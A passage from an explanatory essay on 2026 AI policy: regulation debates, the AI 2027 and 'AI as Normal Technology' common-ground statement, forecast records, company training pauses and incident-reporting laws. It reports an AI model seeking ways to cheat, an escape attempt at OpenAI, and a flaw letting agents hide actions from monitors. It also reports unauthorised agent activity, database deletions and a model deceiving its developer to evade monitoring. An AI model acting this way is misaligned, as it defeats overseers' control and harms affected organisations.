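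Neither approach deals fully with the July attack. A ban on open models would not have prevented it, because the main model behind it was unreleased. Better defences at Hugging Face would not have stopped that model from looking for ways to cheat. Addressing that kind of risk requires someone to oversee what happens inside the developer.

Amodei wants the law to require such oversight, but his proposal has led to its own dispute about concentrated power. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that it makes the regulator a single point of failure, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules, since they can afford the most lawyers. Le Pogam runs an AI company and may prefer light regulation, but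 a regulator that depends on the industry for its expertise could well fail in the way he describes.

### What the two camps agreed on

The two sides disagree less about the next few years. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out eleven points of agreement with Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors on *AI 2027*, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. The statement began at a workshop where Kapoor, Larsen and others spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

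Both sides expect AI to behave as a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans in virtually every task, but faster and more cheaply. Both also accept that the result would not be normal if strong AGI arrived and came into use within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen, because they think such a system would have to learn from the real world, which is slow. The median forecasts of Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035, later than their forecasts when they published *AI 2027*.

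A year on, their forecasts have a mixed record. They thought that AI could match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, which looks on course. One of the tests they named was ARC-AGI-3. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used features OpenAI had designed. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that high scores would not show that AI could do the corresponding jobs. Hong's trial at Epoch AI supports that warning, since none of the leading models met the standard expected of an employee.

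The group also said it would not be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The deleted databases of 2026 and the low consistency that Rabanser and colleagues measured fit this forecast, although it has three years to run.

Both camps predicted that AI would still not independently discover new science in early 2029, and that prediction has fared worse. By late November 2026, according to Mowshowitz, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unsolved since 1859. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, until Anthropic cut it to 76,000. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, describes the solution as AI-written. The prediction may still hold on a strict reading, because the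 proof had a human co-author and mathematics does not need the slow experiments that most sciences do. But it is already in doubt, more than two years before the date it was made for.

The group also expected that AI would not be able to work on its own for long periods until strong AGI arrived. That view is harder to defend after July, when agents kept up an attack for days without human direction, though a changing group of agents sustained it rather than any individual agent.

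The two camps agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also agreed that no current AI system should have independent control of a data centre, a nuclear weapon or a government's decisions. They wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to examine models during and after training, and the law to protect whistleblowers. Both backed safety research, including work on monitoring a model's reasoning and examining its internal workings. Narayanan and Kapoor supported this research even though they consider catastrophic misalignment highly speculative.

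Both camps also thought it would be dangerous for AI to improve rapidly in secret. METR's review of Anthropic shows how hard secrecy is to avoid. Anthropic gave METR sensitive data but removed much of it from the published report. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others speed up theirs.

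### The pauses and laws of 2026

OpenAI paused training in September in response to an escape attempt and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Before restarting, the company cut its training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in much web software. The pause also led to the repair of this ordinary fault, which attackers could have used to run their own code on other people's systems.

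METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reported on 22 October that an earlier review had found further weaknesses at OpenAI. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

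Anthropic slowed down without a particular incident prompting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to areas such as safety and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects have continued.

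Six weeks is a short time for a company moving at twice last year's pace. Even if all its work had stopped during the delay, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four advanced models between mid-October and 18 November. Without a law, a cautious company loses ground to competitors that may not slow down at all.

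*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases the case for such a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can build its successors, and a slower pace for advanced AI generally. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend it. He opposes a complete halt, which he considers impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

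Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal of their own a few hours later. They want to limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, with developers able to relax the limits as they show that their safeguards work. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it.

Several governments already require companies by law to report incidents, but they define an incident differently. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. It defines these by their effects, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, regardless of whether the cause was a misaligned goal or an ordinary bug.

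The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, until December 2027 at the earliest. Rules for the most powerful models have therefore come into force well before rules for many everyday decisions. The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, so the delay is weak evidence that concern about loss of control distracts lawmakers from ordinary AI failures.

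California's law, in force since January 2026, focuses more on the cause. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. California also makes large developers explain how they use outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. New York City has required an independent bias audit since 2023 for software that helps employers choose staff.

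The July attack injured nobody, so whether California's definition would cover it depends largely on how a court would read the words about deception. The PocketOS deletion is a simpler case. An AI agent could wipe the records of 1,000 small companies in the same way, and its developer would probably not have to report it.
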